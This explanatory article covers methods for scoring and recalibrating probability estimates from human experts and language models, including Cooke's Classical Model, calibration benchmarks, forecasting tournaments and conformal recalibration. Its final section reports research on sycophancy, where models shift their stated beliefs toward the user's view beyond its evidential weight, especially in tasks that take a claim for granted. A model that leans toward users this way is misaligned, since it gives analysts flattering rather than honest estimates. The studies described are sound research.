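Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, describe each step. For each of N seed questions, the experts give a 5%, a 50% and a 95% quantile. These three numbers create four bins, and the true value should fall into them with probabilities 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. The analyst counts how often it did, and computes the relative information of the observed shares s to the stated probabilities p:

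I(s, p) = Σ s_k × ln(s_k / p_k)

I(s, p) is zero if the shares match the probabilities exactly and grows as they diverge. For a calibrated expert and independent questions, 2N × I(s, p) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which describes how much mismatch chance alone produces among four bins. The calibration score is the probability that a calibrated expert would show a mismatch at least as large as the observed one.

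Suppose that 4, 6, 6 and 4 of 20 true values fall into the four bins, so that the expert's 90% ranges hold only 12 of them. The shares are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, and the statistic is

2 × 20 × [2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.05) + 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.45)] ≈ 12.4

Chance would produce a value this large for only about 6 calibrated experts in 1,000, so the calibration score is 0.006. Other results for 20 questions show what the score picks up:

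| True values in the four bins | Inside the 90% range | Statistic | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 18 | 0 | 1 |
| 4, 6, 6, 4 | 12 | 12.4 | 0.006 |
| 1, 16, 2, 1 | 18 | 12.4 | 0.006 |
| 0, 10, 10, 0 | 20 | 4.2 | 0.24 |

The expert with counts of 1, 16, 2 and 1 has exactly the right coverage for the 90% ranges, but 17 of the 20 true values lie below the medians. Checking only the ranges would miss this bias. The expert with counts of 0, 10, 10 and 0 may have given absurdly wide ranges but still scores a respectable 0.24.

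Small differences in the score mean little. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave the same ranges for ten questions. One of them also got four medians exactly right. Exact hits count towards the bin below the median, so that expert scored 0.39 while the other scored 0.83. Hanea and Nane suggest treating any score above about 0.05 as good calibration. About three quarters of the 530 human experts whom Cooke and colleagues reviewed scored lower than that.

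The score also depends on the number of questions, because it measures the evidence against calibration, not the size of the error. This matters for language models because analysts can give them long question sets. If a model's 90% ranges hold 86% of the true values in 1,000 independent questions, with the misses split evenly between the two ends, it scores about 0.001, lower than the human expert whose ranges held 60%. Hanea and Nane correct for this by keeping the observed shares but computing the statistic as if everyone had answered the same, smaller number of questions. If that number were 20, the model would score 0.96.

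### The information score and the weight

A second score deals with ranges that are too wide. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's quantiles and the true value, and extends it by 10% on each side. The information score compares the expert's distribution with an even spread over that interval:

Σ p_k × ln(p_k / r_k)

where r_k is the share of the interval that bin k takes up. The analyst averages this over all the questions.

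On a scale from 0 to 100, quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 get an informativeness score of 0.55. Halving the range, with quantiles of 40, 50 and 60, roughly doubles the score to about 1.15. But Hanea and Nane also list an expert with quantiles of 15, 17 and 75, who scores about 1.15 even though that range is three times as wide as 40 to 60, because 45% of the probability lies between 15 and 17. The score also depends on the rest of the panel, since one expert's extreme answer widens the scale and makes everyone else look more informative.

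An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. The analyst takes the weighted average of the experts' distributions, called a linear opinion pool. The analyst can score the pool like another expert, and usually chooses the cut-off that gives it the best combined score.

Calibration dominates the product because it can vary by factors of thousands, while information rarely varies by more than a factor of about ten. An expert with a calibration score of 0.006 and an information score of 2 has a product of 0.012. If the only other expert had scores of 0.40 and 1, the first would get 3% of the weight, or none with a cut-off of 0.05.

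### Do the weights help?

Colson and Cooke compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. Performance weights scored better in all but one study, but the test favored them because it used the same seed questions that had set the weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticizes an earlier comparison of this kind for reusing the seed questions and for judging the result by calibration times information, the formula that had produced the weights.

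The fairest test would use the questions the experts were hired to answer, but the true answers to those rarely become known. Colson and Cooke instead set the weights on 80% of the seed questions, tested them on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights had the better combined score in 26 of the 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues later extended the comparison to 49 studies, and performance weights scored better in 42.

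Performance weighting had the advantage because its pools were much more informative, which made up for their lower calibration scores. In the larger set, the average calibration score on the test questions was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights, while a perfectly calibrated source would average 0.50. *What is a Good Calibration Question?* (Hemming, Hanea and Burgman, 2021) also reports that performance weights did better on the combined score but not on calibration. Splitting the seed questions therefore resolves the objection to reusing them, but not the objection to the scoring measure. The loss of calibration matters to an analyst who wants a prior, because an overconfident prior can outweigh good data.

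Earlier critics had found less of an advantage for performance weights. Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the missing question. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but none when they extended the analysis to 40.

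Colson and Cooke reply that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives heads a probability of 0.8, another gives it 0.2, and a coin lands heads and tails equally often. If the experts are weighted by how well they predicted the tosses, their weights are equal and the pooled probability of heads is 0.5. Removing one tail gives the first expert four times the weight of the second, so the pooled probability of that tail is only 0.32. The example is correct and shows why Clemen's method could understate the benefit of performance weights. However, Cooke co-wrote both of the large reviews that favour them.

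Weighting can help only if experts differ in skill. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If the differences were luck, the real panel's average calibration score should have been above the 95th percentile of the shuffled ones in two or three of the 49 studies, but it was above it in 20. Experts do seem to differ in skill, though Cooke and colleagues estimate that about a fifth of the panels had no real differences.

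For single best guesses, most of the gain comes from pooling the experts' whole distributions instead of averaging their medians, and performance weights add less. The typical error from averaging medians was 1.46 times the error from taking the median of an equally weighted pool, and 1.65 times the error with performance weights.

### When the seed questions depend on each other

Cooke's chi-squared comparison treats every seed question as an independent test. In one study of political violence, eight of the 21 questions asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, each for a different region. If attacks had surged worldwide that year, an expert who failed to foresee it could have been penalized eight times for one mistake.

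*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, October 2026) gives a correction for dependence between questions. It uses the design effect, the factor by which dependence inflates a calibrated expert's statistic on average. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the effective number of questions, and the simplest correction also divides the statistic by the design effect. With a design effect of 2, the 20 questions in the worked example count as 10, the statistic falls from 12.4 to 6.2, and the calibration score rises from 0.006 to 0.10.

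To estimate the design effect, Calleo describes each question by attributes such as its region, period and type of quantity, and assumes that two questions are more strongly related the more attributes they share. Calleo then estimates the strength of this relationship from the experts' answers and the true values. If every true value is higher than an expert's estimate, the cause could be a shared shock or an expert who always guesses low, and one set of true values can't fully separate the two.

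In Calleo's simulations with 100 strongly dependent questions, 68% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05, when only 5% should have. A more elaborate version of the correction cut this to about 9%. In three real studies, 21, 18 and 20 seed questions carried as much information as about 11, 13 and 11 independent ones, respectively. But the verdict on an expert can depend on the assumptions used in the correction. One expert on terrorism scored 0.015 before correction and from 0.017 to 0.145 after it.

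The corrected scores did not improve the pooled forecasts in the simulations, and sometimes made them slightly worse. The original scores understated every expert's calibration, but this mostly reduced the weight of experts who should have had less weight anyway. The correction is more useful for deciding whether a source is calibrated than for setting weights.

Calleo also derives an upper limit on the effective number of questions. If the correlation between any two questions, measured by where the true values fall in the expert's distributions, is at least ρ, the effective number stays below 3.684/ρ. For a correlation of 0.25, the limit is about 15, whether the analyst asks 50 questions or 50,000. A thousand questions from one narrow field may therefore provide little more information about a model's calibration than a short questionnaire of the kind given to human experts.

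### Choosing seed questions for a model

*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) notes that the main drawback of extra seed questions for human experts is the time they take to answer. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seed questions. They prefer questions about the future to questions about the past, and questions from the target's field to questions from a neighbouring one. In their example, an analyst asks in November about vaccination rates that the World Health Organization will publish in December.

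A language model's calibration should be tested on questions whose answers were not yet public when its training text ended. Otherwise, a good score may only reflect contamination, meaning that the answers were in the training text. Zheng and Zhang, for instance, took their seed questions from public exam benchmarks. A journal's publication date isn't a sufficient safeguard, because results often appear earlier in preprints or conference talks. If the model can search the web, the answers must also be unavailable there. Each new model needs a fresh check, since its training text may include answers that were missing from its predecessor's.

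Seed questions should take the same form as the target question. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who were good at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. A model's record on multiple-choice questions is similarly weak evidence about a prior it gives for a success rate, such as Beta(18, 2).

The evidence that seed questions must come from the same field is more mixed. Hemming and colleagues found that weights from irrelevant questions performed about as well as weights from relevant ones. But the experts couldn't adapt their knowledge to very different fields, and their performance on irrelevant seed questions didn't accurately predict their performance on new questions. Hemming and colleagues recommend equal weights if no relevant questions are available. Seed questions from the target's field are the safer choice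 for a model as well.

The laboratory with the new procedure could use its own unpublished results to test the model, such as the success rates of 20 earlier procedures, if it ran each one often enough to know the rate well. Questions about these results would be new to the model and would closely resemble the target question. But if the same two technicians ran all 20 procedures on the same equipment, the model's errors would probably be correlated, and the 20 questions might provide only as much evidence as ten independent ones.

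## How well calibrated language models' priors are

In April 2026, researchers asked eleven language models for 95% ranges for quantities, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious, and the ranges contained the true value less than half the time. In July, the organisers of a forecasting competition reported that the best AI systems had probably become as accurate as top human forecasters, but their questions were mostly about events, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A laboratory's success rate is a quantity, so the April result is closer to what an analyst needs to know about a prior.

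### Forecasts of events

The July result came from ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate forecasting record. Some of its questions come from data series, such as share prices, and others from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Companies can enter whole systems, which may include search tools, specially trained models or several models working together.

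The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several entries were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. If the top system, from Cassi AI, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. These results are consistent with either parity or a small human lead. The superforecasters last answered questions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable every year.

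Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions, which tend to require more judgment than the data series. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that some of these questions can be answered from climate records or sports databases. It adds that nobody has checked whether the top systems forecast independently or mostly copy market prices. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but the second objection matters for scientific priors because a new laboratory procedure has no market price to copy.

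Metaculus, a forecasting site, avoids the problem of old human forecasts by giving professionals and bots the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in summer 2026, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability the professionals gave the actual outcome divided by the probability the bots gave it. A gap of 0.26 points is equivalent to the bots giving the outcome 59.8% when the professionals gave it 60%. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap was 20 points, equivalent to 49% against 60%.

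Only the best bots matched the professionals, and only when their forecasts were combined. When Metaculus pooled all 274 bots, they trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, a gap comparable to that between forecasts of 53% and 60%. Four of the ten professionals also beat every individual bot. An analyst who asks an ordinary chatbot a question shouldn't assume that it will do as well as the ten best systems in a tournament.

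### Estimates of unknown quantities

Testing a model's estimates of quantities requires questions whose answers it can't simply recall, so Renda and colleagues asked for averages over randomly chosen subgroups. Their 178 statistics came from three datasets, on American jobs, company finance and health. They defined the subgroups with up to three conditions and kept a result only if the conditions shifted the average by at least 5%, so that a model couldn't do well by always giving the overall average. Nineteen of the statistics had no conditions, and some of those, such as the average weight of American adults, have been published.

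The average worth of the models' priors, about five observations, hides large differences between fields. Renda and colleagues compared priors from o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, with estimates from 5 or 30 real observations and a flat prior. They also combined the model's prior with the same observations to see whether it improved the estimate. The table gives the share of statistics for which the model's prior, or the posterior that used it, was closer to the truth:

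| Dataset | Prior alone against 5 observations | Prior alone against 30 | Posterior with 5 observations | Posterior with 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 37% | 9% | 71% | 71% |
| Company finance | 51% | 51% | 70% | 82% |
| Health | 74% | 38% | 70% | 50% |

The job priors were poor on their own but still improved most estimates when combined with data. This can happen because two noisy estimates often err in different directions, so averaging them cancels part of the error. Averaging helps only if the prior isn't so confident that it outweighs the data, and the job priors were, if anything, too wide. In the health data, the benefit disappeared by 30 observations, as one would expect from a prior worth about five observations. In company finance, the benefit grew with more data, probably because a few enormous deals can distort an average of 30 companies and the prior reduces that distortion.

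A win rate doesn't measure the size of the errors. Most models' average error was no smaller than the average error from five observations, and some models' was much larger. The priors were therefore often slightly better than five observations, but sometimes badly wrong.

The width of a prior was a poor guide to the size of its error. If a model is well calibrated and its errors follow a bell curve, 80% of the true values should fall within 1.3 standard deviations of its prior means. In company finance, the range that held 80% of the true values extended about three standard deviations from the mean for even the best models, so their priors were less than half as wide as they should have been. Wider priors tended to have larger errors in the health data, but not reliably in the other two fields.

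Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, found much worse overconfidence. They wrote 400 similar questions from job and health data, a personality survey and national health statistics, and asked the models for a best guess and a 95% interval. The intervals contained the true value only 9 to 44% of the time, depending on the model and how long it reasoned. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 42.6%, while the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 9.5%.

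If the errors followed a bell curve, 44% coverage would mean the intervals were about 3.4 times too narrow, and 9% coverage would mean they were about 17 times too narrow. A prior's weight is inversely proportional to the square of its width, so a prior that is 3.4 times too narrow counts for about 11 times as many observations as it should. Correcting for this would shrink the 20 observations in the running example's Beta(18, 2) to about two.

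For percentages in the American health survey, the median of the models' best guesses was 18%, while the true median was 40%. A constant guess of 50% would have been closer than the models' guesses about 39% of the time. The models did much better on personality traits, where they beat the constant guess 89% of the time.

Across all the models that could reason for longer, doing so widened the intervals without significantly improving coverage or accuracy. Comparisons between effort levels are slightly unfair, because some models skipped hard questions at low effort. DeepSeek-Reasoner used its whole allowance on reasoning and gave no valid answer to 89% of the questions, which made it look unusually accurate on the few it did answer.

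### Predictions of scientific results

Tests on scientific findings share features with both groups of tests. A paper's publication is an event, but predicting the paper's result requires the kind of specialist knowledge that goes into a prior.

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CUSP, the largest test, which is built from 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. Six models answered several kinds of question about these advances. When asked which of four methods would lead to an advance, GPT-5.4 chose correctly 79% of the time, and its expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, was about 3 percentage points. When asked whether an advance would happen by a given date, no model was right more than 53% of the time, while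 answering "no" to every question would have scored 57%. The models were also overconfident on these questions, with expected calibration errors of 16 to 31 percentage points. GPT-5.4's calibration therefore depended heavily on the type of question, even though both types came from the same papers.

The yes-or-no result is weaker evidence about foresight than it looks. GPT-5.4 did about as badly on advances published before its training data ended (50%) as on later ones (49%). If the difficulty were predicting the future, the earlier questions should have been easier. Many questions whose answer is "no" are altered versions of real findings. For example, one true claim was that certain drugs would enhance opioid pain relief in mice without extra side effects, and the altered claim was that they would not enhance it. The models may have struggled to recall such details or to tell a real finding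 from a plausible alternative.

Wu and colleagues also asked the models when each advance would become public. Every model tended to answer too late, with a median error that ranged from four months to more than two years across models. This is partly because of how the questions were chosen. Every event in the set had happened by March 2026, so the set left out any advances that a model might have predicted but that came much later or never. Even a well-calibrated forecaster would therefore look too pessimistic.

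In a second test, *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models directly for the results of experiments. They took 405 experiments in physics, chemistry and biology from papers published after March 2025 and described each setup to the models, with web search switched off. The models got 14 to 26% right, and human specialists got about 20%.

The specialists were much better than the models at judging which results they could predict. They rated how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment, and their accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they considered impossible to about 80% on those they considered very feasible. The models also rated feasibility, but their accuracy was about 20% at every rating. The models' accuracy did rise with the specialists' ratings, so the models could predict some of the results, but their own ratings didn't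 identify which ones. An analyst could therefore ask a specialist whether the question is answerable from existing knowledge before giving the model's answer any weight.

### Why the results differ

The tournaments compare AI with people, while the interval tests compare a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. A model could match human experts at estimating quantities and still miss its 95% target by a wide margin, because most of the experts in Roger Cooke's studies were poorly calibrated too. None of the interval tests described here included people, so they don't show whether a human expert would have done better. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to add quantile questions and a new round of superforecasts to ForecastBench in autumn 2026, which would allow a direct comparison.

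The intervals fell too far short for the difference in standards to be the whole explanation. The most useful evidence on the rest comes from *QuantSightBench*, a test that combined features of both sides. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked models for 90% intervals on 1,000 numbers that would appear in the news between September 2025 and January 2026, such as the year's shortfall in the supply of silver. The models could search about 320,000 older news articles. Their intervals contained the true value 61.5 to 79.1% of the time, which makes them 1.3 to 1.9 times too narrow on the bell-curve assumption. The models were still overconfident when asked about current affairs with a search tool, but far less so than in the test by Hobor and colleagues, where the intervals were 3.4 to 17 times too narrow.

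#### The kind of question

A forecast for a yes-or-no question is a probability between 0 and 1, but to forecast a quantity, the model also has to work out the scale. In Qin and Andriushchenko's test, most models' intervals contained the true value more than 80% of the time when it was between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of the time when it was above 100,000. Priors for success rates may suffer less from this problem than priors for salaries or cell counts, because success rates have a fixed scale.

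In the spring 2026 round at Metaculus, however, the bot team did slightly better than the professionals on numerical questions and slightly worse on the others. This is weak evidence because there were only 27 numerical questions, but it suggests that a good forecasting system can handle quantities about as well as skilled people when both can look up recent figures.

#### The wording

Hobor and colleagues asked for "a 95% confidence interval", which a model could interpret as the kind of interval published with survey results. If 500 people answer a survey and 18% say yes, that interval is about 3 percentage points either side of 18%, and it reflects the chance involved in choosing those 500 people. A model that imitated such intervals would give a narrow range even if it had no information about whether the true figure was 18% or 40%. Renda and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by telling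 the models to express their uncertainty about the true average.

The effect of this wording is untested, but other changes to the prompt affect coverage. When Qin and Andriushchenko left out the 90% target and let GPT-5.4 choose its own confidence level, coverage fell from 75% to 68%. An analyst should state the confidence level in the prompt and explain that the range has to account for what the model itself doesn't know.

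#### Search tools

Search seems to explain part of the difference, but its effect depends on whether the answer can be found. In Qin and Andriushchenko's test, news search generally improved the intervals, especially for weaker models. News reports from the summer had largely settled the answer to one of their questions, the confirmed death toll of a plane crash months earlier.

Hobor and colleagues found that web search can make models' estimates less accurate. They asked four models 25 questions from each dataset again, this time with search on, and compared the new answers with the earlier ones. The median error rose by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 77% for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2, which had been the least accurate of the four, seemed to improve, but not significantly. Errors probably rose because the exact statistic wasn't online and the models found a related one instead, such as a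 national figure for a question about a small subgroup. The experiment was small, so the percentages are rough.

Sehwag and colleagues found a similar pattern without any search. Background facts chosen by specialists raised the models' accuracy by about 3 percentage points, while those the models wrote themselves usually lowered it. For a scientific prior, adding a few relevant studies picked by someone who knows the field is probably safer than letting the model search openly.

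Many rounds of searching can be a sign that a model's range is too narrow. In Qin and Andriushchenko's test, coverage was about 86% when a model searched and reasoned for one round, and about 65% when it continued for five. They think the models kept searching because the questions were hard. An analyst who sees a model search many times should therefore widen the model's range.

#### Harnesses and training

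A forecasting harness is the software around a model that breaks a question into parts, runs searches and combines several answers. Cassi's system works this way and adds another model that reviews the reasoning before giving a final probability. In the spring round at Metaculus, the best bot that used only the organisers' standard prompt came 18th of 173. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. If so, a harness and special training together add about as much as half a year of progress. That is useful, but too little to explain why the same generation of models could look so good at forecasting events and so bad at estimating quantities.

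Training on questions that have already resolved could also improve calibration, because it would penalize the model each time it was confident and wrong. Some of the leading systems use specially trained models. For example, Torchcast, a company whose three entries topped ForecastBench's early results in July, combined its own models with commercial ones. But leaderboards rank complete systems, so we can't use them to separate the effect of the training from that of the harness.

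#### Base rates

A base rate is how often something has happened in similar cases. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) argues that AI's main advantage in forecasting is that it can find a base rate for almost every part of a question. A model can do research in half an hour that would take a skilled forecaster a week. De Neufville works with a company that builds such systems, but the argument fits the results. Political and economic questions have long histories, and "nothing changes" is often a good first guess. About two thirds of the yes-or-no questions in the spring Metaculus round resolved as "no".

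New scientific results have fewer obvious precedents, but in the running example the laboratory has the success rates of 20 earlier procedures and could include them in the prompt as a base rate. The model would then have seen the answers, so the analyst couldn't test it on those 20 results in the ordinary way. The analyst could instead hide one result at a time and ask the model to predict it from the other 19.

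#### Older models

The tests of quantities used older models than those available to the latest tournament systems. Renda and colleagues tested no model newer than 2025, and the newest models in the other tests were from the generation of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Stronger models were available by the end of 2026, and the published figures may well understate how well calibrated they are. In the test by Qin and Andriushchenko, newer models generally did better than their predecessors, but sometimes only slightly. For example, coverage was 74.6% for GPT-5.1 and 75.3% for GPT-5.4. An analyst with a newer model should test it, and until then has little reason to assume that it is no longer overconfident.

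### Widening the ranges with conformal recalibration

A model that is consistently overconfident is easier to correct than one whose errors follow no pattern. Conformal recalibration uses a model's errors on a set of calibration questions with known answers to work out how much wider its ranges should be. It doesn't need access to the model's internals.

Suppose the laboratory wants a range that will contain a new procedure's success rate with 90% probability. It asks the model about its 20 earlier procedures without revealing the results, and then takes these steps:

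1. For each earlier procedure, the analyst divides the model's error by the width of its range. If the model guessed 0.80 with a range from 0.70 to 0.90, and the true rate was 0.60, the score is 0.20/0.20 = 1. When the guess is in the middle of the range, any score above 0.5 means that the true value fell outside.
2. The analyst sorts the 20 scores from smallest to largest and picks one of them. For n questions and a target of 90%, it is the score at position (n + 1) × 0.90, rounded up. Here that is 21 × 0.90 = 18.9, so the analyst takes the 19th score. Suppose it is 1.2.
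3. For the new procedure, the model guesses 0.90 with a range from 0.74 to 0.99, which is 0.25 wide. The corrected range is 0.90 ± 1.2 × 0.25. That runs from 0.60 to 1.20, and since a success rate can't exceed 1, the analyst reports 0.60 to 1.

This works because, if nothing distinguishes the new procedure from the 20 earlier ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the order. The probability that it is no larger than the 19th smallest of the earlier scores is therefore at least 19/21, or 90.5%. The argument doesn't assume a bell curve, and it holds for any model, although a bad model gets very wide ranges.

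Hobor and colleagues calculated the correction from 30% of the answers in each group and tested it on the other 70%. Coverage rose close to 95% for most combinations of model and dataset. They report that the multiplier, 1.2 in the example above, was typically between 2 and 5, and say this made the intervals 2 to 5 times as wide. But their formula adds the multiplied width on both sides of the guess, so the intervals became 4 to 10 times as wide. A range from 0.80 to 0.90 would grow to between 0.4 and 1 wide, which gives little or no information about a success rate.

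The correction also needs more questions than the minimum of 15 they recommend for each combination of model and field. With 15 questions and a target of 95%, the formula requires the 16th score, which doesn't exist. It needs at least 19 questions. Even with 30, it uses the largest score, so one unusually large error can determine the width of every later range. An analyst with few calibration questions would do better to aim for 80% or 90%.

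#### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee is an average over all questions of the same kind, so it may not hold for the hard ones alone, which might be the only ones the laboratory cares about. For example, if three quarters of the questions are easy and the rest are hard, ranges that contain the truth for 98% of the easy questions and 66% of the hard ones still reach 90% overall.

Recalibration doesn't correct a biased estimate. If a model's estimate is 18% when the truth is around 40%, the recalibrated range may be wide enough to include 40%, but it will still be centred on 18%. An analyst who turned that range into a bell-shaped prior would put the most probability near 18%.

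The rank argument also depends on exchangeability, the assumption that every order of the old and new questions is equally probable. The questions don't have to be independent. If the same two technicians ran all 20 earlier procedures and will run the new one, their habits affect every score, but the argument still holds. It fails if the laboratory hires someone else for the new procedure, or if it chose to test this procedure because the model gave it an unusually favorable prediction.

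A new scientific question may break the assumption in a more basic way, because calibration questions have already been answered and researchers tend to answer easier questions first. Hobor and colleagues tested the correction under about the most favourable conditions possible, on questions from the same templates as the calibration set. A prior for a procedure unlike anything the laboratory has tried could be much less reliable than its 90% range suggests. The calculation doesn't detect this, so the analyst has to judge how similar the new question is to the old ones.

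### Conditional questions and distant dates

Many scientific priors concern what will happen if somebody acts, such as the success rate if the laboratory switches to a new reagent. A model that forecasts well on ordinary questions may not do as well on these conditional ones. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year before November 2026 and found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement, thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters, and were working on a new measurement.

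Causal questions are harder still. Suppose the laboratory uses an expensive reagent only on its most difficult samples. A forecaster who hears that it will use the reagent should expect a lower success rate, even if the reagent helps. This conditional forecast is correct, but it would mislead someone deciding whether to buy the reagent. Researchers can't score causal forecasts directly against historical events, because only one of the alternatives happens. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using the strategy game Freeciv, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and watch the result. A laboratory can get a similar check by assigning the reagent to samples at random.

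The record also lacks long-range forecasts. ForecastBench publishes early rankings about ten days after an entry and full ones after 50 days, and the Metaculus tournaments use questions that resolve within months. Parity on such questions is weak evidence of parity on forecasts for the next decade. Language models disagreed widely about the ice sheets' contribution to sea level in 2300, and no one alive today will be able to check their estimates against the outcome.

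Forecasts of AI progress have failed even over short periods. Alexander writes that the top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year, and AI did solve one. A single miss proves little, since events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. Repeated misses in the same direction are more worrying, but some experts Alexander consulted doubt that there is a problem at all. One unexpected jump in ability can also make many forecasts wrong at once, so a long list of failures may amount to only a few independent tests.

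## When the model leans toward the questioner's view

Researchers who test calibration usually ask neutral questions, but an analyst with a favourite hypothesis often mentions it in the prompt, and the model's answer tends to move toward it. Some of that movement is reasonable, because an experienced analyst's opinion is evidence. Sycophancy occurs when the model moves further toward the user's stated or implied view than that view justifies as evidence.

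The excess is easiest to see in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Suppose the claim is that the laboratory's new procedure will succeed in more than 80% of trials. When the analyst asks neutrally, the model answers 0.60, which is odds of 1.5. When the analyst first mentions a hunch that the claim is true, the model answers 0.80, which is odds of 4, about 2.7 times as high.

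Whether that is too much depends on the analyst's record. If the analyst has such hunches about 73% of true claims and 27% of false ones, the likelihood ratio is 2.7 and the model gave the hunch the right weight. If the figures are 60% and 40%, the ratio is 1.5. The odds should have risen only to 2.25, a probability of 0.69, and the rest of the increase is sycophancy.

### A hunch counted twice

The analyst wanted an outside opinion to combine with his or her own. If the two have separate evidence and both started from even odds, the analyst can multiply their odds together. But once the model has seen the hunch, its answer already contains the analyst's opinion, and multiplying adds that opinion again. The last column shows the result:

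| Analyst's hunches are right | Correct combination | Model's answer after the hunch | That answer pooled with the analyst's own view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% of the time | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 60% of the time | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 50% of the time | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

In the top row, the model isn't sycophantic and gives the hunch the right weight, but the pooled figure is still too high because it counts the hunch twice. So an analyst who plans to pool has a reason to withhold the hunch even from an ideal model. Averaging the two probabilities instead of multiplying the odds would reduce the double counting but not remove it.

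A good calibration record on neutral seed questions doesn't show whether the model will lean toward the analyst's view. Suppose the model gives each of 100 claims a probability of 0.60 when the analyst asks neutrally, and 60 of them are true. If the analyst mentions favouring all 100, and the model then answers 0.80 each time, its answers are too high by 0.20 on average, because still only 60 of the claims are true.

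### How far models move

Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measured how closely a model's expressed belief follows the user's. They wrote about 11,000 prompts on 349 factual claims, some sceptical and some credulous, and screened out prompts that contained new evidence. Two other language models then estimated how much confidence each prompt and each reply expressed. For each claim, Botas and colleagues fitted the line

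log-odds of the reply = α + β × log-odds of the prompt

The score is the average slope β times 100. A score of 20 means the model moves about a fifth as far as the user, in the same direction.

In ordinary conversation, the flagship models of August 2026 scored from 1 (Claude Fable 5) to 28 (GLM-5.2), and the score of 1 is indistinguishable from zero. Scores were higher when the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted, such as writing a report based on it. In that setting, Claude Fable 5 scored 19 and GLM-5.2 scored 70. A request for a prior can easily take this form, for example when the analyst wants it for a grant application that describes the procedure as promising.

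Suppose a model gives the laboratory's claim a probability of 0.60 when the user sounds undecided. If the user sounds 90% sure instead, a slope of 0.28 raises that probability to 0.74, and a slope of 0.70 raises it to 0.87. The factor of 2.7 in the example corresponds to a score of about 45, which is higher than any flagship's score in conversation but well within the range for tasks.

The ranking of models is more reliable than their scores. With GPT-5.4-mini as the only judge, every model's score on tasks was 6 to 34 points higher than with Gemini 3 Flash. A low score isn't always good, since a model that never changed its answer for any reason would score zero.

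The Pander Score gives the user's opinion no weight as evidence, which is sensible for the public questions it uses but not for a laboratory where the user may know something relevant. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tried to separate how far a model moves because an opinion is evidence from how far it moves because the opinion is the user's. They asked for a probability with no opinion in the prompt, then with the opinion of a named third party, and then with the same opinion presented as the user's own. The opinion should be about equally informative from either person, so any further movement when it is the user's is due to the user.

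The split varied widely between models. For GPT-4o mini, a third party's opinion multiplied the odds by about 1.4, and attributing that opinion to the user instead multiplied them by only another 1.08. For Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, the third party's opinion had almost no effect, but attributing it to the user more than tripled the odds. Most of the models were small or are now old, so the method is more useful today than the figures.

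Atwell and colleagues also checked whether the movement made the models less rational. They calculated the posterior that Bayes' rule requires from each model's stated prior and likelihoods, and compared it with the posterior the model gave. When GPT-4o mini had already moved too far on the evidence, the user's opinion pushed it further and raised its typical error by about 10 percentage points. When it had moved too little, the same pressure reduced its typical error by about 10 points, which Atwell and colleagues call being right for the wrong reason.

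The first half of that result follows from arithmetic, because raising an estimate that is already too high must increase the error. The second half is more interesting because the push could have overshot. So an analyst can't judge whether a model is sycophantic by whether its answers improve when it hears an opinion. The benchmark is slightly unfair to the models, however, because the calculated posterior gives the user's opinion no weight.

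### Why the model moves

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) argues that models revise their answers in response to all sorts of claims in the prompt, and that sycophancy occurs when they give an unsupported claim too much weight. People often explain sycophancy instead as approval-seeking, because human raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them and developers train models on those ratings. The paper argues that this explanation gives the user too large a role.

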